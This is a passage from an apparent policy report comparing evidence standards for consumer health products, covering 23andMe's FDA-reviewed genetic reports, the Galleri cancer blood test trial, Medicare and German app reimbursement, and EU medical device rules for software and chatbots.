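| Two | 101 | 101 (100%) | 5 |

The chip met the 99% threshold in every row. Its one error was to report two copies for a person who had one. Even a low rate of this error matters because people with one copy are far more common than people with two. Out of 10,000 people of European descent, about 2,390 have one copy and 180 have two. If the chip misreads one in 127 people with one copy, it will wrongly report two copies for about 19 of them. About 199 people would then be told they have two copies, and this would be correct for 90.5% of them, which is the figure in the FDA's summary.

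A single error is a poor basis for such an estimate. The confidence interval for people with one copy runs from 95.7% to 99.9%, so the share of correct "two copies" results could be from about 64% to 99%. The company also chose the samples from its own customers because it already knew their genotypes. If those genotypes came from the same chip, as Innolitics says they did for a later report, the study would include very few people whose variant the chip consistently misses.

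The FDA also made 23andMe test its customers' understanding, which it seldom has to ask of a company whose results go to doctors. The rules set out the design in detail:

- Participants must be varied in age and education, and have no experience of the test or the company.
- They answer questions before and after reading an educational module and a sample report, within a limited time.
- The company assigns them to different reports at random.
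- The questions cover the test's purpose, its limits, the meaning of the result, what to do next and what else affects the risk.
- At least 90% of answers must be correct for each of these concepts, although the FDA may accept another standard for some.

Innolitics reports 694 participants and overall comprehension above 90%. 23andMe applied for clearance of a report on the MUTYH gene, which can raise the risk of bowel cancer. Its *510(k) Summary* (2018) gives average comprehension scores of 90.7% to 96.1% for the main concepts. In slides, 23andMe (2022) stated that it had consistently passed the 90% mark.

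These are good results for a subject as confusing as genetic risk, but a report that passes at 90% can still leave one reader in ten with the wrong idea about, for example, what to do next. Participants also read about somebody else's result shortly after a lesson, and a person who has just learned of their own risk of Alzheimer's may read less calmly. The questionnaires tested what people understood, but what they would do matters more. The Oxford chatbot study measured this in a described situation, although its patients were invented too.

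### Rules for the companies that followed

When the FDA grants a de novo request, it creates a category that later products can use and sets special controls, which are conditions every product in the category must meet. 23andMe's studies therefore became a template for its competitors.

Some of the controls could almost be replies to GAO's findings:

| What GAO found in 2010 | What the 2017 controls require |
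|---|---|
| Companies gave the same person different risks | A statement that another company's test may give a different result |
| Limits for some ethnic groups were hidden or missing | Information before purchase and for each variant on whom the result applies to |
| Staff could not explain alarming results | Details of how to reach a genetic counsellor or similar professional |
| Customers might treat a risk as a diagnosis | A statement that the test does not diagnose disease or guide treatment |

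A company must test at least 20 samples containing each common variant and at least three containing each rare one. It must publish its performance data on its website. It must also let customers choose separately whether to see results for serious diseases with little prospect of prevention or treatment.

The standard for clinical validity was lower than the standard for accuracy. 23andMe could rely on published research linking variants to diseases instead of running its own study. A variant needs only a likelihood ratio reliably above one, meaning that it is more common in people who develop the disease than in those who don't. A ratio of 1.1 would raise a 10% risk to 10.9%, and with enough research participants, even an effect that small could meet the minimum. The company has to report the size of the risk when the data exist, so an attentive customer could see that such a result hardly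 matters.

The 2017 category excluded prenatal tests, tests for responses to medicines, cancer tests that might lead to risky procedures, and tests for variants that nearly guarantee a disease. 23andMe had to submit new de novo requests for its reports on BRCA variants and responses to medicines, and the FDA set further controls for them.

### One review, then many reports

To avoid repeating a full review for every disease, the FDA exempted carrier tests from premarket notification, as long as they follow the special controls, and adopted a one-time review for risk reports. After its first authorisation, a company can add risk reports of the same type without going back to the agency. It must still do the studies and meet the thresholds, but the FDA does not check the work before customers receive the results.

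This is a reasonable way to save work. A new report uses the same saliva tube, chip and laboratories, so the FDA has already examined most of the ways it could go wrong. The main new questions are whether the chip reads the extra variant accurately and whether the research supports the stated risk, and the controls set a standard for both. The weakness is that the FDA would have to catch a company's mistake after the report is on sale.

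Cancer reports stayed outside the exemption, but in 2023 the FDA approved a plan that lets 23andMe add variants to its BRCA report without a new review. To qualify, the chip must agree with sequencing at least 99% of the time and get at least 99% of results right at each of two laboratories. The plan, described in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, covers only small DNA changes in the two BRCA genes, and only those with a proven link to a high risk of cancer.

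The agency was less strict about whether customers understood their results. According to Innolitics, 23andMe did not run a separate comprehension study for the 2018 BRCA report and relied on the one from 2017. For the 2023 expansion, it supplied customer service records, user feedback and reports of problems. Complaints are a poor measure of comprehension, because a customer who has misunderstood a result usually doesn't know it. The FDA's summary still includes the 2018 warning that the report "detects only three variants", apparently because nobody updated the text.

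### A true result that reassures wrongly

The three original BRCA variants are the most common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. More than 1,000 others also raise the risk of cancer, according to the warnings in Innolitics' *23andMe PGS Genetic Health Risk Report for BRCA1/BRCA2 (Selected Variants)*. The test could therefore identify all three variants correctly and still miss most carriers in the general population.

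Even the expanded report has this problem. The FDA's 2023 summary estimates how many of the known cancer-related variants the 44 account for:

| Ancestry | Share of cancer-related BRCA variants covered |
|---|---|
| Ashkenazi Jewish | More than 90% |
| African American, European, Hispanic or Latino | About 30–40% |
| South Asian | Up to 35% |
| East Asian | About 5–25% |

Suppose a woman's mother has a BRCA variant but nobody knows which one. The daughter has a 50% chance of having inherited it. If her test report covers 35% of the variants found in people of her ancestry, a negative result lowers that chance only to about 39%. With 90% coverage, it would fall to 9%. Women with such a variant have a 45% to 85% chance of breast cancer by age 70, so a daughter with a 39% chance of carrying one still has a strong reason to see a genetic counsellor.

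This limit appears in the report, and the comprehension rules require a question about the test's limits. A negative result changes very little for most users, because they have no family history and their chance of having a variant was already small. False reassurance is most dangerous for people who took the test because a relative had cancer. A study of the general public can pass the 90% mark without showing how well this group understands the result.

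The Bloom test has the same gap on a smaller scale. 23andMe's *Let's talk about Bloom Syndrome* notes that the test looks for one variant, so a person with a negative result could still be a carrier. A reviewer who checks only whether the chip reads the selected variants correctly would find nothing wrong with either test.

### Raw data and the services that interpret it

Only a small fraction of the 500,000 positions on 23andMe's chip appear in reports that the FDA has authorised. Customers can download the rest as a file. Websites such as Promethease compare these files with databases of published research and list what each variant might mean. The websites do no laboratory work, so they pass on any errors in the file. The FDA reviewed 23andMe's reports but has not reviewed the websites' interpretations.

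In 2018, Stephany Tandy-Connor and colleagues at Ambry Genetics, an American clinical laboratory, published a study of 49 patients whose doctors had sent samples to confirm variants in their consumer raw data. The laboratory found that about 40% of the variants were not in the patients' samples. Consumer companies or interpretation services had also labelled some real variants as raising the risk of disease when clinical laboratories considered them harmless.

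Almost all of the data in a raw data file are correct, so the 40% figure does not apply to the whole file. The patients in the study had an alarming result that somebody thought worth checking, and alarming variants tend to be rare. If one person in 100,000 has a certain variant and the chip wrongly reports it once in every 10,000 people, then 100,000 customers would produce one true finding and about ten false ones. The study was also small, with around 50 findings, so the true share of false alarms among similar patients could plausibly be from just over a quarter to just over half. Ambry sells confirmatory tests, so it had a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the finding is consistent with the arithmetic above.

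If a patient is considering surgery, a clinical laboratory should repeat the test first. Deciding what a regulator should do is harder. 23andMe's validated reports and its unvalidated data come from the same saliva sample, and a customer who has heard that the FDA authorised the service could easily assume that the authorisation covers both. Chatbots can now read the unvalidated data too, which makes an interpretation even easier to get.

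### Was the FDA right to step in?

Critics of the 2013 letter argued that people have a right to information about their own bodies and should not need permission from the government or a doctor to see it. They also pointed out that the FDA had described possible injuries without naming one customer who had suffered them. Robert Green, a medical geneticist, and Nita Farahany, a law professor, wrote in *Nature* in 2014 that the agency was being overcautious and should not restrict these tests without evidence of harm.

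The right to one's own data is a strong argument against banning access to it, but a less convincing defence of selling an interpretation that nobody has checked. A customer who is wrongly told that she has a BRCA variant has not received information about herself. The letter also left 23andMe free to provide the raw data. But this also supports the critics' case, because people who could not buy the company's reports could still take their files to websites with even less oversight.

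The lack of recorded harm is harder to weigh because no one was systematically looking for it, and a woman whose cancer appears years after a false negative may never connect the two. On the other hand, the FDA could have required a warning on the BRCA and medicine reports instead of telling 23andMe to stop marketing the whole service. Bionity's *FDA's warning to 23andMe is a welcome step toward responsible oversight* quotes Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society supporting the agency, and her group stressed that 23andMe's marketing presented the product as medical.

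The later studies support both sides. The chip was extremely accurate for the variants that 23andMe submitted, so the fear of widespread laboratory errors in those reports was mostly unfounded. But the company submitted only a selection of what it had sold. It was selling reports on 254 conditions in 2013, and the FDA authorised risk reports for ten in 2017. Customers went several years without such reports because of the review, but they then got published accuracy figures, clearer warnings and a test of whether they understood those warnings. 23andMe had not finished the necessary studies in its first five years on the market, which suggests that it would not have produced this evidence as quickly without pressure.

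### Polygenic scores and embryo tests

The FDA's template works best for one variant with a well-known effect. Companies increasingly sell polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of thousands or millions of variants to estimate the risk of a common disease. Two companies can choose different variants, weight them differently and send the same person different scores, which is the difficulty GAO found in 2010. In a legal analysis of how the FDA should treat polygenic risk scores, Park and Cohen include the changing evidence and the lack of agreement on methods among the features that set the scores apart.

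Some of these scores already appear alongside reviewed reports. In a note to health professionals, 23andMe explains that some of its predisposition reports meet FDA requirements, while others rest on its own research and "have not been reviewed by the FDA". Research on millions of customers may well produce useful predictions, but readers who miss the difference won't know that one report passed the accuracy and comprehension requirements and the next may not have.

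Clinics and companies also offer scores for embryos created through IVF, so that parents can choose which one to implant. In June 2025, Nucleus Genomics announced a service for comparing embryos at $5,999, and Orchid was charging $2,500 per embryo that year. They sell these as laboratory services, without the premarket review that 23andMe's authorised reports went through. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 that polygenic embryo tests were not yet appropriate for clinical use.

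Embryo scores are unusually difficult to validate. A company can test a score on adults, including siblings, but it would have to wait decades to see whether people born from the chosen embryos develop fewer diseases. Advertised reductions in risk can also sound larger than they are. If a disease affects 1% of people and selection lowers the risk by 30%, three fewer children in every 1,000 would develop it. Some parents might find that worth the money, as long as the company tells them both the relative and the absolute reduction.

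The 2025 court ruling that a laboratory's testing service is not a device could make such products harder to regulate. The ruling left the special controls for consumer genetic tests in place, and 23andMe would have trouble claiming the ruling's protection. The court had in mind a single laboratory that tests a sample at a doctor's request, but 23andMe sells a collection kit, sends the samples to outside laboratories and interprets the data with its own software. A company that owns its laboratory and has a doctor approve each order looks much more like the court's example. If such a company can avoid review, its competitors have less reason to spend years on accuracy and comprehension studies. No court has yet decided how far the ruling extends to tests that consumers buy for themselves.

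### What transfers to AI advice

A genetic test stays the same long enough for a regulator to judge it. 23andMe's chip checks a fixed list of variants, and its software inserts the results into prewritten report templates. Researchers could therefore compare every reported variant with sequencing and show volunteers the same words that customers would read. An AI product such as a watch that gives one of two possible notifications could go through almost the same process, at least until the company changes the algorithm.

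A chatbot writes a new report for each user. A company could test whether people understand 100 of its answers, but the next customer will read different ones. It could also measure accuracy on a set of common conditions, although in the ChatGPT Health studies, small changes to the same case could alter the advice. Keeping one version of the model in service would at least ensure that the company sells the product it tested, but the company would still lack the fixed list of questions and answers that the genetic studies depended on.

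The one-time review would be an even poorer fit for chatbots. The FDA can let 23andMe add a BRCA variant without a new review because an extra variant doesn't affect how the chip reads the other 44, and the plan specifies in advance what counts as a pass. But retraining a chatbot to give better advice about asthma may also change its answers about chest pain.

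## Who has required proof that a test benefits the people who take it?

In the United States, the organisations that pay for tests or recommend them have usually been the ones to require proof that a test improves health. When the FDA authorised 23andMe's genetic reports, it assessed whether they were accurate and whether customers understood them, but not whether customers became healthier. Medicare asks for evidence of benefit before it pays for a test. But when customers pay for a test themselves, the company doesn't need to convince an insurer and can sell it for years before anyone knows whether it helps.

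### What customers did with their genetic results

Genetic testing companies promised that people who knew their risks could act to prevent disease. Bloss, Schork and Topol (2011), of Scripps, studied whether they did in *Effect of Direct-to-Consumer Genomewide Profiling to Assess Disease Risk*. They enrolled 3,639 people who bought a discounted Navigenics test that estimated their risk of more than 20 common conditions. About six months later, the 2,037 who completed the follow-up reported no significant change in fat intake or exercise, and no significant increase in screening tests.

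The researchers also found no increase in anxiety, and about 90% of participants had no test-related distress. This weakens a common argument for restricting such tests. But 44% of those enrolled did not complete the follow-up, and people upset by their results might have been more likely to drop out. The study also had no control group and relied on self-reports.

The Impact of Personal Genomics (PGen) study surveyed new customers of 23andMe and Pathway Genomics before they got their results and again six months later. The researchers could link each person's answers to their test results. Gray, Gollust and colleagues analysed 762 of these customers in *Personal Genomic Testing for Cancer Risk* (2017). Those with a raised risk of cancer were not significantly more likely than the others to change their diet, exercise more or go for cancer screening. Men with a raised risk of prostate cancer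 were more likely to change their use of vitamins and supplements (22% against 7.6%). That may not have helped them, since a large trial had already found that vitamin E supplements increased the risk of prostate cancer.

PGen also tested one of the FDA's fears from 2013, that customers would change their medicines without asking a doctor. Of 961 participants, 54 said they had changed or started a prescription medicine because of their results. Nine of them, about 1% of all participants, had not consulted a health professional. This was uncommon, at least among customers who were mostly well educated and willing to fill in surveys.

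In *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (*BMJ*, 2016), Hollands, French and colleagues combined 18 controlled trials that compared people who received DNA-based risk estimates with people who did not.

| Behaviour | Studies | People | Effect of giving genetic risk information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 6 | 2,663 | Odds ratio 0.92 (0.63 to 1.35) |
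| Healthier diet | 7 | 1,784 | 0.12 standard deviations better (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | 0.03 standard deviations worse (0.13 worse to 0.08 better) |

None of these effects was statistically significant, and the review found no increase in depression or anxiety. The evidence was mostly low quality, and the wide range for smoking is consistent with a modest effect in either direction. Still, these results offer little support for a company's claim that its risk reports change habits.

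Most of this research concerned variants that raise the risk of a disease slightly, and people may respond differently to a larger risk. In a small 2013 study, 23andMe researchers interviewed customers who had learned that they carried a BRCA variant. Most of the women sought medical advice, four had preventive procedures after a confirmatory test, and testing of relatives identified 13 more carriers. The participants were volunteers in a company's own study, but some clearly used the information in ways that could prevent cancer.

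### What insurers and screening experts ask for

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some disabled people, can pay only for care that is "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness or injury. When CMS, which runs Medicare, decides whether to cover a test nationally, it looks for evidence that doctors use the result and that patients do better because of it.

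The FDA and CMS judged amyloid scans by different standards. The scans detect amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved a tracer for the scans in 2012, after a study compared scans with brain tissue examined after death. In 2013, CMS accepted that the scans could detect amyloid but found too little evidence that patients benefited, because no treatment at the time could remove the protein. It agreed to pay for one scan per patient, and only within approved studies.

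The largest of these studies, IDEAS, found that doctors changed their plans for more than 60% of patients after seeing the scan. But over the next year, about 24% of the scanned patients went into hospital, compared with 25% of similar patients who had not been scanned. The researchers had aimed for a reduction of at least a tenth. CMS dropped its national restriction in October 2023. By then the scan had become more useful, because doctors could prescribe drugs that remove amyloid and needed to know who had it.

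Medicare generally doesn't cover screening, which means testing people who have no symptoms, unless Congress has allowed it. Medicare can add a preventive service if the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of independent experts, gives it an A or B grade. Most private insurers must also cover services with those grades without charging the patient. The Task Force weighs the benefits of screening against its harms, including false alarms and unnecessary treatment. It gives a D when it recommends against a service and an I when the evidence is insufficient.

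Several of its grades cover the same ground as consumer products:

| Screening of people without symptoms | Grade | Similar consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure in adults, measured with a cuff | A (2021) | Watch notifications |
| Atrial fibrillation from age 50 | I (2022) | Watch notifications |
| Skin cancer, by a clinician's examination | I (2023) | Skin photo apps |
| BRCA testing for women without a relevant family or personal history | D (2019) | Genetic health reports |

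The Task Force did not find enough evidence that skin cancer screening by clinicians does more good than harm, so an app could become as accurate as a dermatologist and still have no proven benefit as a screening tool. The grade for blood pressure screening is more favorable, but it applies to cuff readings. Apple would need its own evidence to claim the same benefit for a watch that misses more than half of people with hypertension.

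A company that charges $4 for a mole check has little reason to seek a grade from the Task Force. A company selling an expensive test has more reason, because most people won't pay for it themselves. GRAIL, a cancer testing company, ran a large randomised trial of a test it was already selling. One reason it gave was that insurers and large health systems need evidence that a test improves outcomes across a population and that its benefits outweigh its harms (GRAIL, 2025).

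### A cancer test on sale before its trial ended

GRAIL's Galleri test looks for signs of more than 50 types of cancer in one blood sample. Tumours shed DNA fragments into the blood, and these carry patterns of chemical tags (methylation) that differ from those of healthy cells. According to McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?*, GRAIL uses AI to interpret the patterns. The software reports whether it found a cancer signal and, if so, where the cancer probably started.

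The company launched Galleri in the United States in mid-2021 as a laboratory-developed test and had sold about 420,000 tests by September 2025, RTTNews reported. Customers typically pay $700 or more. They need a prescription, so Galleri isn't strictly a direct-to-consumer product, but most buyers pay for it themselves, so these sales don't have to meet an insurer's demand for evidence.

The NHS-Galleri trial began in August 2021 and took its last blood samples in July 2024. It enrolled 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 in England and randomly assigned half to have the Galleri test once a year for three years, alongside their usual care. Everyone gave blood, but only people in the test group could receive a result. The main question was whether the test group would have fewer cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV, when a tumour has grown into nearby tissue or spread to distant organs. The researchers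 counted 12 types of cancer for this purpose and hoped for a 20% reduction, according to Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*.

They did not find one. GRAIL (2026) published these results in May:

| | Stage III and IV together | Stage IV alone |
|---|---|---|
| First year of testing | 19% more | 9% fewer |
| Second year | 5% fewer | 22% fewer |
| Third year | 12% fewer | 26% fewer |
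| All three years | 3% more | 14% fewer |

The confidence interval for the combined result runs from 8% fewer late cancers to 14% more, so a 20% reduction over this period is very unlikely.

The fall in stage IV cancers is more promising but less certain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.2% to about 26% fewer cases. GRAIL calls this "nominally" significant, while Levin-Scherz, a physician who writes for employers, describes it as not significant. The interval just excludes zero, but when a trial's main result is negative, researchers who then examine many other outcomes will sometimes find an apparent effect by chance.

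The trial also measured the test's accuracy. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports 1,801 positive results over the three years, and doctors found cancer in 937 of those cases (52%). Cancer was diagnosed within a year of 2,114 negative results. The test therefore found about 31% of the cancers, so a person with a negative result learned little. Its specificity was about 99.5%, far better than that of the skin apps and most of the chatbots described earlier.

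### Why finding more cancer may not save lives

A test can find more cancers without reducing the number found at a late stage. Suppose a control group has 100 cancers at stage III and 100 at stage IV. If screening reduced stage IV cancers by 14% and raised the combined total by 3%, as in the trial, the test group would have 86 cancers at stage IV and 120 at stage III. Fourteen of the 20 extra stage III cancers could be in people who would otherwise have reached stage IV, which may well be good for them. The other six might be cancers that are also present in the control group but haven't been found yet.

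GRAIL gives both explanations and expects the control group to catch up with longer follow-up. That is plausible, especially since the excess of late cancers appeared in the first year, when the test would find tumours that had been growing unnoticed. But the company also describes Galleri as proven to increase "earlier cancer detection (Stage I-III)", although its own trial counted stage III as late.

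Some of the additional cancers may also be **overdiagnosed**, meaning they would never have caused symptoms or death. Unlike a false positive, an overdiagnosed tumour is real, but it might grow so slowly that the person would have died of something else first. Treatment can harm these patients but cannot help them. Nobody can tell who they are, and they may believe the test saved their lives.

After doctors in South Korea began widely offering ultrasound scans of the thyroid, the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses rose. By 2011 it was 15 times the 1993 rate, but deaths from the disease had barely changed. Thousands of people had their thyroid removed, and most of them then needed hormones for life.

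The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reported that doctors in the NHS-Galleri trial diagnosed 3,637 cancers in the test group and 3,400 in the control group. If the difference of 237 shrinks over the next few years, the test mostly found cancers sooner. If it persists, many of the additional patients were probably overdiagnosed. The published results don't yet show which happened.

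Survival figures don't settle this either. GRAIL points out that in England 24.7% of people diagnosed with stage III oesophageal cancer live for five years, compared with 6.2% at stage IV. But survival time starts at diagnosis. If a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do, finding it at 64 instead of 68 makes him a five-year survivor without extending his life. Because of this effect, called lead-time bias, screening trials normally count deaths in both groups. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* describes NHS-Galleri as the first screening trial to use late-stage cancer as its main measure.

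Counting late-stage cancers is quicker than counting deaths, but it has misled researchers before. A British trial of ovarian cancer screening with more than 200,000 women found about a quarter fewer stage IV cancers among those who had annual blood tests. But after 16 years, about 0.6% of women in both the screened and unscreened groups had died of ovarian cancer. Galleri's results could be different because it looks for many cancers, some of which respond better to early treatment. A researcher quoted in The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* says that for many of these cancers, nobody has the data to use late-stage diagnoses to predict deaths. GRAIL disputes the comparison because the earlier trials each screened for a single cancer.

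The NHS-Galleri trial's *What happens next?* says the researchers plan to look at deaths in a few years' time, as well as anxiety and value for money.

### The same evidence before a regulator and a payer

An FDA advisory panel considered Galleri on 23 September 2026. All ten members agreed that it was safe, six thought it was effective, and seven thought its benefits outweighed its risks, with two against and one abstaining (Mogensen, *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle*). One supporter called his vote "a hopeful rather than an accurate one" (ABC News, *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail*, 2026). The panel objected to the phrase "early detection" because GRAIL had not shown that the test achieved it.

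The FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit when deciding whether to approve the Galleri cancer test, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026). The agency took a similar approach to 23andMe, but the stakes are higher with Galleri. A positive result leads to scans and sometimes biopsies, and the FDA's chief reviewer warned that the test would falsely reassure many people whose cancer it missed.

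Payers have been harder to persuade. NHS England had planned to pilot Galleri alongside the trial if the early results looked extremely promising, but decided against it. An editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted by Levin-Scherz, gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test is ready for population-wide screening. Major American health plans don't cover it.

In January 2026, Congress created a route to Medicare coverage for multi-cancer tests that the FDA approves. The news site of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reports that coverage will start in 2029 and be subject to clinical benefit, while POZ, a health magazine, gives 2028 as the starting date. If the FDA approves Galleri without considering clinical benefit, Medicare may be the first American body with the power to require proof of it, seven or eight years after the test went on sale.

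### Germany's bargain with app makers

Germany has applied a payer's standard to software. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe certain health apps, known as DiGA, which public insurers must pay for. The maker must show the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices that its app meets requirements for safety, data protection and quality, and that it has a "positive effect on care". This effect can be a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms, or an improvement in how patients manage their illness or get treatment.

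A company without that proof can still apply for a provisional listing. It must present early data and a study plan, then produce the results within 12 months, with a possible extension of another 12. Insurers pay for the app during this period. If the study fails, the app loses its listing. M-sense Migräne, a migraine app, left the directory in 2022 after its maker could not demonstrate the expected benefit.

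By the end of 2024, 68 apps had entered the directory, according to the national association of public insurers. Only 12 had proof of benefit from the start, and about nine had left. The insurers reasonably complain that they pay for most apps before anyone knows whether they work, at prices largely set by the makers in the first year. But American customers bought Galleri on similar terms, and nothing obliged GRAIL to stop selling it when the trial missed its goal.

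The evidence behind a permanent listing is also weaker than the term suggests. Most studies compare an app with usual care or a waiting list, and participants rate their own symptoms. They know whether they have the app, so some of the improvement may come from expecting it to help. Even so, comparing users with people who don't have the app provides stronger evidence than almost any American wellness product has.

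### What if people simply want to know?

Many people value information about their bodies even if it doesn't make them healthier. Someone who learns of a high risk of Alzheimer's disease may want to retire earlier, move closer to family or arrange their finances, and no measure of health would count that planning as a benefit. In the REVEAL trials, researchers gave adults who had a parent with the disease their result for the APOE gene. Those who learned that they had the higher-risk form were considerably more likely to change their long-term care insurance, and learning their result did not cause a significant lasting rise in anxiety or depression. In the PGen study, only 2% of customers regretted taking the test and 1% reported being harmed by the results.

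On this view, whether customers ate less fat is irrelevant. People buy ancestry reports and weather apps without proof that they benefit, and adults can decide for themselves what is worth $99.

Personal value is a good argument against banning accurate tests, and the findings on anxiety strengthen it. It doesn't justify selling inaccurate results or claiming to prevent disease. A company that relies on this argument should advertise knowledge without promising better health, but promising to catch cancer early sells more tests than offering information that may not help the buyer.

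Testing can also burden people other than the buyer. Someone who pays $700 for a cancer test may need scans that an insurer or a public health service pays for, and may take an appointment from a patient who already has symptoms. A 2026 study in *JAMA*, summarised by epocrates, linked the NHS-Galleri trial to modest delays in cancer diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to extra demand for diagnostic tests.

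## Do European and British rules demand more evidence?

The European Union demands more evidence than the United States for much of the software that counts as a medical device, and its rules cover such software even when the risk of harm is low. But the rules apply only if the maker gives the product a medical purpose, so wellness bands and general chatbots can avoid them too. Great Britain still uses older rules, under which some symptom checkers need no outside review.

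### Which software counts as a device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), took effect in May 2021. Its definition of a medical device includes software for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national representatives, publishes non-binding advice on applying the regulation. According to its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), software qualifies as a device only if it does more than store, send or look up data, and does so for the benefit of individual patients. A program that analyses one person's symptoms for a medical purpose therefore qualifies, but a medical atlas doesn't.

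MDCG is stricter than the FDA in two ways. It makes no exception for software that advises lay people, and its examples of device software include a smartwatch app that alerts the wearer to an irregular heartbeat. It also says the risk of harm does not affect whether software is a device. The FDA leaves some symptom checkers alone because it considers them low-risk, whereas the EU uses risk to decide which class a device belongs in.

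### How Rule 11 sorts software

The classes, from lowest risk to highest, are I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is also in IIa by default, but is in IIb if a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

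Read literally, the rule could put almost any diagnostic app in class III, because a missed disease can kill. MDCG narrows it to harm that is "reasonably likely" to follow from wrong information, and offers a table as a rough guide:

| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives decisions about care | Software only informs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
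| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

MDCG puts one program that analyses images for melanoma in class III. The maker of a phone app might argue that its app belongs in a lower class because it only helps people decide whether to see a dermatologist, but a user who photographs the same mole could be just as badly misled.

Fertility apps show how much the stated purpose matters. An app that uses body temperature and period dates to help a woman conceive is in class I, while one that does the same calculation but is sold for contraception is in class IIb. This distinction is more defensible than the American boundary between wellness and medicine, because a wrong answer has different consequences for the two users.

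### The evidence and who checks it

A company must carry out a clinical evaluation by collecting and assessing the clinical data on its device, running a study if the existing data are insufficient, and continuing to gather data after sale. MDCG advised in 2020 that an evaluation of software should check whether the output relates to the condition, whether the software processes its input correctly, and whether the results are valid in the intended users. These checks cover analytical and clinical validity. The company must also consider the knowledge, experience and education of the people who will use the device.

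The regulation also requires a clinical benefit, but defines it broadly enough to include better diagnosis. A company can therefore meet the requirement by showing that its app detects a disease accurately, without following users to see whether they become healthier. Germany requires more evidence before its insurers pay for an app permanently.

Article 7 of the regulation bans misleading claims about what a device does. MDCG reads this as requiring clinical evidence for any claim about a product's medical purpose. Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* notes that the article also covers advertising. The requirement resembles the FTC's substantiation rule, but under the regulation a reviewer looks at the evidence for most software before it goes on sale.

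That reviewer is a **notified body**, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess devices. The maker chooses and pays this body, which creates a conflict of interest, although national authorities supervise the body's work. If the device passes, the maker can put a CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 notified bodies for medical devices. Makers of class I software do not need a notified body and declare for themselves that they meet the rules.

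A CE mark is not proof of high accuracy. SkinVision's app already had one when it did worse than dermatologists in the study described earlier. Buyers may also struggle to find the evidence behind the mark, because makers have to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. On this point the FDA did better with 23andMe, requiring the company to put its accuracy figures on its website.

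### Old products and a looser future

Under the earlier directives, most diagnostic apps could be class I. Machal (2022) examined ten symptom checkers sold in the EU as class I devices, whose makers had declared their own compliance. Rule 11 would put most such products in class IIa or higher, but the EU has repeatedly extended the deadline for existing devices. Some can stay on sale under the old rules until the end of 2028, provided their makers do not significantly change the design or purpose. An AI company that regularly retrains its model may struggle to meet that condition.

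The EU rules may become weaker. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed lower risk classes for some software, and any product that drops to class I would no longer need a notified body. The Commission would also accept a wider range of clinical data and let more companies rely on non-clinical data alone. Certificates, which now last up to five years, would have no maximum term, and notified bodies would instead review products periodically.

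The Commission argues that the present requirements are sometimes out of proportion to the risk, and that small companies may withdraw useful devices or delay new ones. It proposes letting a company and its notified body agree in advance which changes need no new approval. That would suit software that changes often, as long as the agreement specifies what the company must test each time.

The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position in December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal. The member states agreed on their own position the same month. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version would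 mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Its members earn money from those checks, but the warning about fewer checks is consistent with what the Commission proposed.

### The maker's purpose still decides

These requirements do not apply to a product without a medical purpose. The EU determines the purpose from what the maker states on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in its clinical evaluation. American regulators can look beyond the maker's own statements, so in theory a maker that words its claims carefully may find the European rules easier to avoid.

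The EU's highest court confirmed in 2012 that equipment for investigating the body is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose. The case concerned a system for recording brain activity, made by BioSemi. A competitor wanted the system kept off the market because it had no CE mark, and BioSemi replied that it was not for medical use. The court pointed out that many sports products measure how organs work without having a medical purpose.

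That reasoning helps the makers of fitness bands. MDCG lists fitness apps among the software that isn't a medical device, but it puts devices that measure vital signs such as blood pressure at home in class IIa. A band that estimates blood pressure to help athletes recover could be classified either as a fitness product or as a medical device. There was a similar ambiguity over WHOOP's band in the United States.

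General-purpose chatbots benefit from the same rule because their makers sell them for writing, coding and many other uses. A health version is harder to defend. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* repeats that the feature is not for diagnosis or treatment, but also says ChatGPT can send users updates about new health trends it detects in their data. The European definition of a medical device also includes monitoring, prevention and prediction, which that disclaimer does not address. OpenAI could reply that noticing a change in someone's sleep is not monitoring a disease. That reply would be weaker if the trend were rising blood pressure in a user whose connected records list hypertension.

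### Tests that laboratories make for themselves

The EU has its own exemption for in-house tests, in Article 5(5) of the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which covers tests on blood, saliva and other samples. It is much narrower than the American one:

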